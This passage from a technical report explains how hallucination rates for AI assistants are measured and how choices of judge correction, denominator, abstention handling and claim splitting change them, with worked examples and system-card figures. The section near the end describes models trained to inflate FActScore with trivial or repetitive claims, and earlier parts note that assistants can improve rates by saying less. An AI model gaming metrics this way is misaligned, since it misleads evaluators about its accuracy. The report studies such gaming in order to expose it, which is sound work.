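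If the judge flags a larger share of claims in the human-checked sample than in the full set, the sample probably has a higher error rate than the full set, so the formula lowers the estimate. λ (lambda) controls the size of this adjustment. It is near 0 for a poor judge, which leaves the error rate from the human labels almost unchanged, and approaches 1 for a very accurate judge.

Suppose the library has 10,000 claims, and people label a random 250 of them and find errors in 10%. The judge flags 14% of the same 250, but only 12% of all 10,000. For a judge with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the best λ is about 0.6, so the estimated error rate is 10% + 0.6 × (12% − 14%) = 8.8%. The margin of error falls from about 3.6 points with the human labels alone to about 2.7.

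The better method depends on where the human labels come from. Prediction-powered inference is safer when each assistant has its own random sample of human-labeled claims, because it doesn't assume that the judge is equally accurate for every assistant. But Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased if the share of wrong claims in the sample differs from the share in the claims being measured, as it might with an old audit. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stays valid in that case, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed.

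### When the correction fails

The most serious failure occurs when the judge catches a larger share of one assistant's errors than of another's. Suppose two assistants both get 10% of their claims wrong, and the judge has 95% specificity for both but catches 90% of the first assistant's errors and 60% of the second's. It flags 13.5% of the first assistant's claims and 10.5% of the second's. Correcting both rates with the average sensitivity of 75% gives 12.1% and 7.9%, which widens the false gap from 3.0 to 4.3 percentage points.

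Fiedler shows this with real data. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. A judge's raw verdicts made Gemma look 12.7 points less accurate, and a correction shared between the two models increased that gap to 33.0 points. The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Prediction-powered inference with separate samples ranked the models correctly but overstated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points.

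Reusing a correction from another system is risky for the same reason. When Godbole and Jia did this for RAGTruth, the estimated error rate was off by an average of 7.2 points instead of 14.4 for answers to everyday questions, but by 26.9 instead of 15.4 for descriptions of businesses. They advise against using the system with the fewest errors for the audit, because it makes too few to measure how well the checker catches them.

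The formula is also unreliable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 100%, because it then divides by a number near zero. Nor can it correct for a judge that flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* points out that a flagged rate of 0% from such an insensitive judge is almost no evidence about the true rate.

Finally, the audit may be too small. With 12% of claims flagged and 80% sensitivity, the corrected rate is 11.7% if specificity is 97%, but 5.6% if it is 92%. Measuring a specificity of 95% to within one point takes about 1,800 correct claims. If an assistant gets 1% of its claims wrong, that one-point uncertainty is as large as its error rate, so a smaller audit can't reliably distinguish the assistant's errors from the judge's.

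## Choosing the denominator

Once the labels are settled, the difficult part of calculating a rate is choosing what to divide by. The table shows five ways to score the library dialogue from the same seven labels.

| Unit | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with an error | 3 of 7 (43%) | How likely is a single statement to be wrong? |
| Sentences with an error | 2 of 3 (67%) | How risky is it to quote a sentence? |
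| Turns with an error | 2 of 2 (100%) | How often does a visitor get a reply with something wrong in it? |
| Dialogues with an error | 1 of 1 (100%) | How many visitors leave with at least one false or unfounded belief? |
| Leaflet facts conveyed correctly | 4 of 8 (50%) | How much of the leaflet reached the visitor intact? |

The error rate rises with the size of the unit because one mistake makes a whole sentence, turn or dialogue count as an error. Rates based on large units can also fail to show improvement. If the assistant had given the right opening days, its claim-level rate would have fallen to 2 in 7, but both turns would still contain an error.

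The link between the claim-level and response-level rates is simple if errors are independent. If each claim has a probability *e* of being wrong, and a response has *n* claims, then:

share of responses with an error = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

An assistant that gets 2% of its claims wrong will make at least one error in 8% of its responses if they have 4 claims each, and in 33% if they have 20. Measuring errors per response rather than per claim therefore penalises long answers.

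### Claims and responses in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI publishes a system card, a document about safety tests, with each major model. The cards are a good case study because OpenAI has used both denominators in them, and the results sometimes differ a lot.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking with its predecessor, o3, and the faster gpt-5-main with its predecessor, GPT-4o. A grading model with web access checked responses to prompts typical of ChatGPT use. The table shows the figures from OpenAI's chart, including the o3 and GPT-4o figures given at the start of this report.

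| Model | Wrong claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

gpt-5-thinking's claim-level and response-level error rates are oddly close, at 4.5% and 4.8%. With about 7.5 claims per response, independent errors at the claim-level rate would affect 29% of responses. Part of the explanation is that the claim-level rate includes minor errors, while the response-level rate includes only major ones. Errors probably also cluster in the same responses. We can't separate the two effects using the published figures.

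The size of the improvement also depends on the denominator. The error rate of gpt-5-thinking was 65% lower than o3's when measured by claims and 78% lower when measured by responses. For gpt-5-main compared with GPT-4o, the reductions were 26% and 44%. But gpt-5-main also made fewer correct claims per response than GPT-4o, so some of its response-level gain may come from saying less.

(The grader is another source of uncertainty. It agreed with human checkers on only 75% of claims. OpenAI looked at the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did. That is reassuring about missed errors, but a 4.5% error rate is still small compared with 25% disagreement.)

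OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), for GPT-5.2, again uses both rates and describes the reasoning version as on par with its predecessors or slightly better. The launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-5.2*, gives a more impressive figure, a 30% relative reduction in responses with errors. Both descriptions can be fair, because a fall from 3% to 2.1% is a 30% reduction but less than one percentage point.

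Results per claim and per response differed most clearly in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). GPT-5.5's claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct" than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes this difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response.

That explanation works arithmetically. Suppose the older model makes 8 claims per response and gets 10% of them wrong, while the newer one makes 10 and gets 7.7% wrong, which is 23% fewer. If errors are independent, the shares of responses with an error are:

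- Older model: 1 − 0.900⁸ = 57.0%
- Newer model: 1 − 0.923¹⁰ = 55.1%

In this example, the newer model makes almost as many wrong claims per response as the older one (0.77 versus 0.80) but more correct ones (9.2 versus 7.2). It is therefore better for someone who wants a lot of information, but offers almost no benefit to someone who needs an answer with no errors. Publishing the average numbers of correct and wrong claims per response would show this directly.

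The card's wording is ambiguous, though. The example assumes that "23% more likely to be factually correct" means 23% fewer errors. Read literally, it means the share of correct claims rose by 23%, for instance from 70% to 86%. That is impossible if more than about 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were already correct, since the new share would exceed 100%. This reading would also require a much bigger change in length to explain the response-level result. If the older model made 8 claims per response, the newer one would have to make about 16. The error reading therefore seems more likely. "3% less often" is also ambiguous, since it could mean a drop of three percentage points or of 3% of the earlier rate. OpenAI could have resolved both ambiguities by printing the four percentages.

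By September 2026, OpenAI had changed its measures again. The system card for GPT-6 Astra gives the share of responses with any factual error, not just a major one, and the share that repeat the error a user had flagged. As with GPT-5.5, the test uses deliberately hard conversations, in which users had flagged errors by earlier models. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures.

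Checking for one known error doesn't require splitting the response into claims, and it doesn't automatically penalise longer responses. But a model can pass by making a different mistake or by not answering. The check also slightly favours new models, because the conversations were chosen for containing an older model's error. If that error was partly bad luck, the older model would often avoid it on a second attempt too. A newer model's low rate of repetition is therefore convincing only when compared with the rate for an older model given a fresh attempt at the same conversations.

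OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on a separate "internal hallucination benchmark", but the results table doesn't specify whether these are percentages of claims, responses or questions. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the figures changed to 2% and 9.4% within hours of first publication and later changed back. While the changed figures were up, Sol's rate was nearly five times Astra's instead of about three times. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model and the test run. That may well be true, but a variation of a few points is large relative to a rate of 4.2%.

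### Response-level audits of news answers

Journalists tend to judge whole answers. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers, serious sourcing problems in 31%, and major accuracy problems in 20%.

The 45% is a share of answers, and it includes answers with poor sourcing or missing context even if every claim in them is true. The study therefore doesn't show that AI gets nearly half of its facts about the news wrong, as people have sometimes assumed. The 20% for accuracy is closer to a count of false claims, but it is also a share of answers. If each answer had 10 claims and major errors were independent, 20% of answers would have at least one when only about 2% of claims were wrong.

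That 20% and gpt-5-thinking's 4.8% are both response-level rates for major errors, but the studies used different questions, assistants and definitions of "major", and one used journalists where the other used a model. The gap between the rates therefore doesn't mean that news is four times as hard.

For a news organisation, the answer is still a sensible unit to count, because readers see the organisation's name on the whole answer and one bad error can damage their trust in all of it.

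### Pooling claims or averaging responses

A claim-level rate can be calculated in two ways. *Pooling* puts the claims from every response together:

pooled rate = total errors / total claims

*Averaging* means calculating a rate for each response or dialogue, then taking the mean. In the library dialogue, the first turn has 2 errors in 3 claims (67%) and the second has 1 in 4 (25%). The average is 46%, compared with a pooled rate of 43%.

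The difference between pooling claims and averaging each conversation's error rate can be much larger. Suppose one conversation has 2 errors in 40 claims (5%) and another has 2 errors in 4 (50%). The pooled rate is 4 in 44, or 9%, but the average of the two rates is 27.5%. They differ because pooling gives the long conversation ten times as much weight as the short one, while averaging weights them equally.

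Sui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TEA-Bench*, chose to average. They tested assistants that give emotional support and can look up facts about the user's surroundings, such as nearby places and the weather. They wanted each conversation to count equally, so that long or fact-heavy ones wouldn't dominate the results. They define three quantities for each dialogue:

- *T* is the number of responses.
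- *F* is the number of responses with factual content.
- *H* is the number of responses with hallucinated content, meaning facts that came from neither the user nor a tool.

They use these to calculate a "hallucination ratio", H/T, and a "hallucination rate", H/F, and average each across dialogues. Without tools, the open model Qwen3-Next-80B had a ratio of 41.9% and a rate of 62.5%. The ratio includes purely sympathetic responses, which have nothing to check. The rate excludes them, as well as any dialogue with no factual content, where H/F would require dividing by zero.

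The hallucination rate counts responses rather than claims, so a response with one invented detail among ten true ones counts the same as a wholly invented response.

The hallucination rate can't be calculated from the averages. For Gemini 2.5 Flash without tools, 54.6% of responses had hallucinated content and 75.7% had factual content. Dividing the first by the second gives 72%, but the published hallucination rate is 64.9%. Dividing the averages gives more weight to dialogues in which a larger share of responses had factual content, and since the result is higher than the published rate, those dialogues must have had higher hallucination rates than the rest.

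Pooling all claims seems best for estimating how far to trust a statement, and averaging the error rates of individual conversations seems best for describing a typical conversation. A large gap between the two results means that error rates differ between short and long conversations.

### Claims that nobody can settle

Suppose a checker finds that 850 of 1,000 claims are true and 50 are false, and can't settle the other 100. There are three plausible error rates:

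- False claims out of all claims: 50 in 1,000, or 5.0%
- False claims out of settled claims: 50 in 900, or 5.6%
- False and unsettled claims out of all claims: 150 in 1,000, or 15.0%

The first rate treats every unsettled claim as true, which can make an assistant that makes obscure claims look more accurate than it is. The second assumes that unsettled claims are wrong as often as settled ones, but they are probably wrong more often, since false claims tend to leave no evidence. The third treats every unsettled claim as an error. The first and third are the lowest and highest possible values of the true rate, so publishing both is most informative.

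The choice of denominator matters for OpenAI's tests on longer factual answers, in which o3 marks each claim as true, false or unsure. OpenAI reports claim-level error rates, but the description of the results doesn't specify whether the total includes "unsure" claims.

If the reference is a fixed document such as the leaflet, the problem mostly disappears, because any claim the document doesn't address counts as invented.

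### What to do with abstentions

An assistant that declines to answer makes no factual claim, so the refusal does not affect a pooled claim-level rate. Its effect on a per-turn average depends on how the checker treats it. If the library assistant answered a third question with "I don't know", its pooled rate would still be 43%. Its per-turn average would stay at 46% if the checker dropped the new turn, but would fall to 31% if the checker scored it as having no errors. The share of turns with an error would fall from 100% to 67%, even though the assistant had made no new claims.

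Abstentions have a greater effect in tests with one short answer per question, such as SimpleQA. The GPT-5 card gives the shares of right and wrong answers on SimpleQA when the models have no web access. The remaining responses are abstentions. The last two columns are calculated from those figures.

| Model | Right | Declined | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of attempted questions | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly |
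|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 5% | 40% | 42% | 89% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 52% | 26% | 54% | 33% |
| o3 | 54% | 0% | 46% | 46% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 1% | 75% | 76% | 99% |

The ranking of the two GPT-5 models depends on the denominator. The small model gave fewer wrong answers overall (26% against 40%), but only because it declined more than half of the questions. When it did answer, it was wrong more often (54% against 42%). Of the questions it didn't answer correctly, the small model declined a far larger share than the large one did.

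Each column suits a different purpose. Someone deciding whether to release a model to the public might care about the first error rate, since it shows how many false answers people would receive. A user looking at an answer wants the second. The third measures how a model behaves when it lacks the right answer, which helps developers trying to discourage guessing.

The card's description of SimpleQA as measuring accuracy "for attempted answers" could mislead a reader. The small model's right and wrong answers add up to only 48%, so the percentages must be of all questions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* confirms this by listing the other 52% as abstentions. It also argues against ranking models by accuracy, because o4-mini was slightly more accurate than the small model, at 24% against 22%, but gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

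An abstention is sometimes the wrong response. An assistant that declines a visitor's question about fines has failed to pass on something in the leaflet, but it is right to decline a question about a car park, which the leaflet doesn't mention. It therefore helps to separate the questions that the reference answers from those it doesn't. AbstentionBench, another test in the GPT-5 card, covers the second kind, with questions that are underspecified or have no answer. gpt-5-thinking recognised 53% of the cases that called for an abstention, and o3 recognised 44%.

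The simplest safeguard is to publish the shares of right, wrong and declined answers. A reader can then calculate whichever rate they need.

### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses the last of the three denominators. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, gave models 6,000 difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software, with no web access. They told the models to answer only if confident. A grading model then sorted the replies into correct (*c*), partially correct (*p*), incorrect (*i*) and not attempted (*a*). Their main measures are:

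hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The index, which the company now calls the net score, runs from −100 to 100. Each correct answer adds a point, each incorrect answer subtracts one, and abstentions count as zero. A model that declined every question would score 0, and would have come fourth among the 36 models in the original test. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but point out that no model came close to declining everything. The most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions.

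A model that declined every question would also have a perfect hallucination rate of 0%. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest rate, at 1%. By the formula, 99% of the questions it didn't get right must have been ones it declined or answered partly correctly.

A model's hallucination rate can differ greatly from the chance that one of its answers is wrong. In the original test, the hallucination rate was 81% for GPT-5 and 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model. But GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and Haiku 16%. If we ignore partially correct answers, GPT-5 was wrong on about 49% of all questions and Haiku on about 22%. As a share of the answers each model gave, that is 56% for GPT-5 and 58% for Haiku, so an answer from either model was about equally likely to be wrong.

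At least one news article gives the wrong denominator. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* defines the hallucination rate as "incorrect answers divided by total answers", then reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate. Those can't both be shares of the same total, since they add up to 142%. The correct denominator is the 46% of questions that the model didn't answer correctly. It gave wrong answers to 88% of those, or about 40% of all questions.

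GPT-5.5 showed the same pattern. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) reports that it had the highest accuracy of any model so far, at 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 usually guessed when it lacked the answer, so it was wrong on about 37% of all questions (86% of the 43% it didn't answer correctly).

On the leaderboard as it stood at the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 4 Argon with the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. We can use the formulas to compare Carbon, which had the highest net score (54), with Fable, which scored 46:

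| Model | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of attempted questions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 7% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 24% | about 69% |

(The approximate figures again ignore partially correct answers.) Fable answered more questions correctly, but it also gave over four times as many wrong answers. Which one is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score counts a wrong answer as exactly as harmful as a right answer is helpful. That may be reasonable for a quiz, but it penalizes wrong answers about drug doses far too little.

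There is still a good argument for the company's definition. Easy questions lower most error rates without revealing much about a model's honesty. The current version of the test drops questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' net scores. If a model had answered all of those questions correctly, removing them would leave its hallucination rate unchanged, because correct answers were never in the denominator. The drawback is that each model has a different denominator. A model that knows a lot is assessed only on the few questions it doesn't answer correctly, and those are likely to be the hardest.

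### Counting what the assistant left out

An assistant can improve all of these error rates by saying less, as it can with FActScore.

Researchers therefore often combine two measures. *Precision* is the share of the assistant's claims that the reference supports, and *recall* is the share of the reference's facts that the assistant conveys. For the library, precision is 4 in 7 (57%) and recall is 4 in 8 (50%). F1, introduced earlier as a measure of overlap between annotators, combines them:

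F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 53%

Recall needs a list of the facts that the assistant should have conveyed. The leaflet provides one, but for an open question such as "Tell me about Ada Brook", no such list exists. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, describe how SAFE and VeriScore get around this. They choose a number, *K*, and treat a response as complete once it has *K* supported claims. If *S* is the number of supported claims in a response, then:

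recall at K = S / K, up to a maximum of 1

*F1 at K* is the F1 score calculated with this version of recall. The library assistant's first reply has 1 supported claim out of 3, and the second has 3 out of 4. With K = 4, their scores are 29% and 75%, which average 52%. With K = 10, they are 15% and 43%, which average 29%. Because the same replies score differently depending on *K*, an F1 at K score can't be interpreted without knowing *K*.

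A high *K* especially penalizes the short replies common in conversation. If a visitor asks whether the library is open on Sundays and the assistant correctly answers "No", the reply makes the one claim the visitor needed, but with K = 10 it would score 18%. The score also does not depend on which facts the assistant conveyed, so ten true remarks about the library's architect would give full recall on a question about opening times. For dialogue, it is better to list the facts in the reference that answer each question and calculate ordinary recall.

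### Weighting claims by importance

Counting every claim equally is also a problem, because a visitor who asked about opening times cares much more about the Sunday hours than about the architect. Wanner and colleagues propose a set of measures called VITAL that account for this difference. A language model is given the question and the list of claims, and labels each claim "vital", "okay" or "less important", regardless of whether it is true. VITAL precision is the share of vital claims that the evidence supports. A stricter version flags the whole response if any vital claim is unsupported.

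To test the measures, they took AI-written answers to 6,733 questions and had a model make two altered copies of each answer. One copy left out the most important piece of information, and the other made it false. For example, the model changed Geronimo from an Apache leader, which is correct, to a leader of the Sioux, and left almost everything else in the answer unchanged. The table gives the results for questions with a single right answer.

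| Measure | Original | Key fact missing | Key fact false |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore (share of claims supported) | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| VITAL precision | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Responses with an unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |
| Recall of vital facts | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |

Falsifying the answer to the question lowered FActScore by only 6 points but VITAL precision by 24, mostly because the denominators differ. The falsified answers had about 22 claims on average, of which fewer than 5 were vital. One wrong claim in 22 lowers a score by about 5 points, while one in 5 lowers it by 20.

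When the key fact was missing, only recall revealed the problem. Neither kind of precision changed much, because there was no false claim to find. The measures also helped much less with open-ended requests such as biographies, where VITAL precision fell by 7 points and FActScore by 5. It is hard to single out one vital fact in a biography, and the model labelled more than 11 claims per answer as vital.

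Another problem with the strictest measure is that it flagged 45% of the original answers, before anyone had tampered with them. Some of those answers may have been wrong, but GPT-4o, an older model, did the splitting, labelling and checking, and a single mistake by it could flag a response.

A checker could instead give every claim a weight. In the library dialogue, suppose the opening days, the hours, the membership rule and the daily fine each have a weight of 3, and the three claims about the building each have a weight of 1. The two distorted claims contribute 6 and the invented prize contributes 1, so the weighted error rate is 7 out of 15, or 47%. Wanner and colleagues leave open where such weights should come from, and it is hard to see how to choose between 3 and 5. Counting only the vital claims avoids choosing weights and gives 2 errors in 4.

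Importance is also different from the severity grades described earlier. "The library opens at 9:01" is a trivial error in an important claim. Combining the two measures would mean counting major errors among vital claims. That count probably matters most to a visitor, but it requires two more judgements per claim.

### How precise is the rate?

The usual margin of error for a percentage assumes that observations are independent, but claims in the same response rarely are. An assistant that misreads a date may also get an age and an anniversary wrong, and a search that returns the wrong page can cause errors throughout a paragraph. Some questions are also harder than others, so errors tend to cluster in the responses to them.

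Suppose a checker labels 100 responses with 10 claims each and finds that 10% of the claims are wrong. The standard error, which measures how much the rate would typically vary from sample to sample, would be this if the 1,000 claims were independent:

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 1,000) = 0.95 percentage points

Now let ρ (rho) be the correlation between errors in the same response. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if each response is either entirely right or entirely wrong. With *m* claims per response, the variance grows by a factor known as the *design effect*:

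design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With m = 10 and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so the standard error is 0.95 × √2.8, or about 1.6 points. The 95% interval around 10% widens from ±1.9 points to ±3.1 points. The 1,000 claims carry as much information as 357 independent ones.

Labelling more claims in the same responses helps little. Even with unlimited claims per response, the standard error for 100 responses would stay above about 1.3 points. Labelling 5 claims in each of 200 responses, also 1,000 in total, would lower it to about 1.3. HalluHard's rule of sampling five claims per response therefore makes statistical sense, as well as saving money.

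In practice, nobody knows ρ in advance, but there is no need to estimate it. Let *k* be the number of responses, *r* the pooled error rate and n̄ the average number of claims per response. If response *j* has *nⱼ* claims and *eⱼ* errors, then:

standard error ≈ (1 / n̄) × √[ Σ(eⱼ − r × nⱼ)² / (k(k − 1)) ]

The sum compares the errors in each response with the number expected from its length. If the errors are concentrated in a few responses, these differences are large and so is the standard error. A *bootstrap* also estimates the standard error, by drawing whole responses at random with replacement, recalculating the rate, and repeating this thousands of times. For conversations with several turns, both methods should treat the whole conversation as the unit, because an early mistake can affect later turns.

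Clustering changes the response-level rate as well. If 10% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, 65% of ten-claim responses will contain at least one error. With a correlation of 0.2, a standard model of clustered errors (the beta-binomial) gives about 43%. Two assistants with the same claim-level rate and response length can therefore have very different response-level rates.

Treating claims from the same response as independent is most misleading when errors are rare. If a checker finds no errors in 300 independent claims, the true error rate is probably below 1%. If the 300 claims instead come from 30 responses, with a design effect of 2.8, that limit is closer to 3%.

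Readers can't work out any of this from a percentage alone. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, complained to Forlini that the GPT-6 Astra system card doesn't even give the number of items in the internal hallucination benchmark. The 4.2% would have a margin of error of about 1.8 points if it came from 500 independent items, and about 0.6 points if it came from 5,000.

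## Testing how far the rate depends on the splitting

The library dialogue's 43% error rate comes from one way of dividing two replies into seven claims. Other, equally defensible ways of dividing the same 36 words give different rates.

| Split | Errors | Claims | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days and hours joined | 3 | 6 | 50% |
| The original split | 3 | 7 | 43% |
| One claim per opening day | 3 | 12 | 25% |
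| One claim per opening day, prize in three parts | 5 | 14 | 36% |
| Original split, prize in three parts | 5 | 9 | 56% |

The claim about the prize splits into three: that the building won a prize, that the prize was national, and that it was for architecture. The leaflet supports none of them, so one invention now counts as three errors. The rate for the same dialogue can be anywhere from 25% to 56%, depending on how its claims are split.

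Splitting can also change the labels. "The library is open Tuesday to Sunday" looks distorted because it misstates the leaflet's line about opening days. A checker who sees only "The library is open on Sundays" may find nothing about Sundays in the leaflet and call the claim invented. There are still three errors, but instead of two distorted claims and one invented, there are now one distorted and two invented. Recording the longer statement that each small claim came from helps to prevent this.

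Joining claims can hide errors completely. Most of "The library is open Tuesday to Sunday, 9 to 5" is right, so a lenient judge might mark it correct, as models did with the multi-part claims in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*. The six-claim split would then give 2 errors in 6 (33%) instead of 3 in 6 (50%).

### Which way the rate moves

The rate falls when a new split divides correct material more finely than faulty material, and rises in the opposite case. To see why, suppose the old split gives *E* errors and *C* correct claims. The new split multiplies the number of errors by *x* and the number of correct claims by *y*, so:

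new rate = xE / (xE + yC)

The ratio of errors to correct claims therefore changes from E/C to (x/y) × (E/C). The rate falls if *x* is smaller than *y* and stays the same if they are equal, however many claims the new split produces.

In the library dialogue, counting each opening day as a separate claim leaves the number of errors at three (x = 1) but raises the number of correct claims from four to nine (y = 2.25), so the error rate falls. Splitting the claim about the prize as well raises the number of errors to five (x = 1.67), which reverses part of that fall. When errors are rare, the new rate is roughly the old one multiplied by x/y, so a split that doubles the errors without changing the number of correct claims raises a 1% rate to about 2%.

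Five of the nine correct claims came from splitting a single claim that had counted as an error. This is typical of distortions, which tend to be mostly right. Inventions are more often wrong throughout, so splitting them finely increases the number of inventions counted.

How the text is split into claims can reverse a ranking even if every label is correct. Suppose two assistants each make 100 statements, with three details in each. Assistant A gets one detail wrong in each of 20 statements, and assistant B invents 15 statements completely.

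| Unit | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole statements | 20 in 100 (20%) | 15 in 100 (15%) |
| Separate details | 20 in 300 (7%) | 45 in 300 (15%) |

B looks better when the statements stay whole, but more than twice as bad when the details are counted separately. Both counts are valid because they measure different things. A reader who sees only one won't know that the other reverses the order.

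The error rate also depends on the reference used to check the claims. If the checker uses evidence about the world and the library's prize was real but only regional, "national" is the only wrong part of that claim. The 14-claim split then gives 3 errors (21%) instead of 5 (36%).

### Seven splits of the same biographies

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, tested this on the biographies that Min and colleagues had collected, 500 from each of 12 models. They split the biographies into claims in seven ways. Five of the methods prompted a language model with different instructions or examples. A sixth also gave the model a grammatical analysis of each sentence. The seventh, PredPatt, built claims directly from the grammar and used a language model only to make them readable. They then used the same checker to calculate a FActScore for each version.

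The table shows four of the splits, of which WiCE's is the coarsest. Wanner and colleagues' own split is the finest, and follows the philosopher Bertrand Russell's idea that a basic statement gives one property of a thing or one relation between two things.

| Split | Claims per biography | Average score, 12 models | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | InstructGPT | Alpaca 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE | 20.2 | 33.0% | 54.8% | 51.4% | 43.2% | 42.8% |
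| FActScore | 32.6 | 35.3% | 55.9% | 52.2% | 43.6% | 46.9% |
| Wanner and colleagues | 43.5 | 33.0% | 51.1% | 48.2% | 40.1% | 44.0% |
| PredPatt | 33.2 | 24.1% | 35.6% | 36.8% | 31.5% | 36.5% |

The coarsest and finest splits give the same average, although the finest produces more than twice as many claims. The rule would predict this if both kinds of material were divided about equally. But individual models' scores moved in opposite directions. From the coarsest split to the finest, GPT-4's score fell by 3.7 points, while that of Alpaca 13B, a much weaker model, rose by 3.8. InstructGPT and Alpaca 65B swapped places in the ranking, as did another adjacent pair lower down.

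PredPatt had a bigger effect, moving GPT-4 from first place to third, probably because many of PredPatt's claims were nonsense. For example, it turned a mention of "civil rights" into "Rights are civil". Only 86% of its claims were supported by the sentences they came from, compared with 94% to 98% for the other methods. Finer splitting can't explain GPT-4's drop, because PredPatt produced about as many claims as FActScore's splitter.

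Wanner and colleagues therefore recommend dropping any claim that the original sentence doesn't support. When they did so, GPT-4 rose to second place under PredPatt, and the two swaps between the coarsest and finest splits disappeared, but Vicuna 13B and Alpaca 13B swapped places. Unsupported claims seem to explain some but not all of the changes in ranking.

They also propose choosing the split that yields the most claims supported by the original sentence. This discourages splitters from inventing claims, but it favours fine splits by design. It would also reward a splitter for listing "The building won a prize" alongside "The building won a national prize", since the sentence supports both.

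### Do newer splitters agree?

Different splitting methods can still produce very different numbers of claims from the same text. *TriQua* ran three methods with one recent model, Qwen3.5-397B. On 157 biographies, each method produced between 3,253 and 3,567 claims. On 200 longer answers about subjects such as business and virology, the totals were 5,198, 10,032 and 10,686. Biographies are full of names and dates, which are easy to separate, so similar totals on them are weak evidence that the methods will give similar totals on harder text.

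(People and models also differ. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), human annotators and ChatGPT divided 66 of 277 sentences into different numbers of claims. ChatGPT produced more claims in 48 of those and fewer in 18.)

A compromise is to keep a claim whole but give partial credit for its parts. TriQua gives the example that France has a population of 64.5 million, as of 2026, excluding overseas departments. If only the year is wrong, the claim scores two thirds instead of zero. Across five models, this kind of scoring reduced the average difference from human-labelled scores from 9.2–10.1 percentage points to 7.9–8.5. But the human annotators had labelled small facts, so a method that also counts small units had an advantage.

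Even the same splitter may not give the same list twice. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of training a small model to be more accurate, using VeriScore to split and check the responses. Two runs on the same responses produced identical lists of claims less than half the time. Lists with small differences can still give similar rates, so this doesn't mean half the scores were unreliable. More seriously, when two of the researchers audited 300 claims, they agreed that 24 weren't claims at all.

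Other counting decisions also had large effects in this study. One of the trained models often gave one-word answers from which VeriScore extracted no claims. On general requests, its share of supported claims was 10.1% if those responses scored zero and 78.1% if they were left out. Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search lowered the scores of models with long answers by about 20 points and changed their ranking. Under web search, those models were within 7 points of each other. Amatya and colleagues conclude that scoring choices mattered more than the training methods they set out to compare.

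The nearest recent evidence about rankings comes from studies that reworded the judge's instructions rather than re-splitting the text. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) ranked four models with five versions of the same instructions. When the task was to judge whether answers were correct, models changed position in 43.3% of comparisons between versions. In *MiroEval* (2026), a test of AI systems that write research reports, new instructions moved factuality scores by up to 2.7 points but did not change the order of the systems. Rankings are more stable when the systems are far apart, so we can't infer much from either result about a new comparison.

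### Raising the score with trivial claims

A model can exploit claim counting by making more statements that are easy to support. *Core* tests this with two models trained to write poor biographies. Some consisted of trivial statements, and others repeated safe facts in new words. A biography of the footballer Adil Rami might mention that he is a professional player, is part of a squad and plays in a league.

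| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2% | 0.7% |

GPT-2 dates from 2019 and knows very little, but its trivial biographies easily outscored the ordinary ones by Mistral, a more capable model.

Core is a filter that sits between splitting and checking. It gives each claim *i* a weight *wᵢ*, then chooses which claims to keep (xᵢ = 1) and which to drop (xᵢ = 0), so as to make this total as large as possible:

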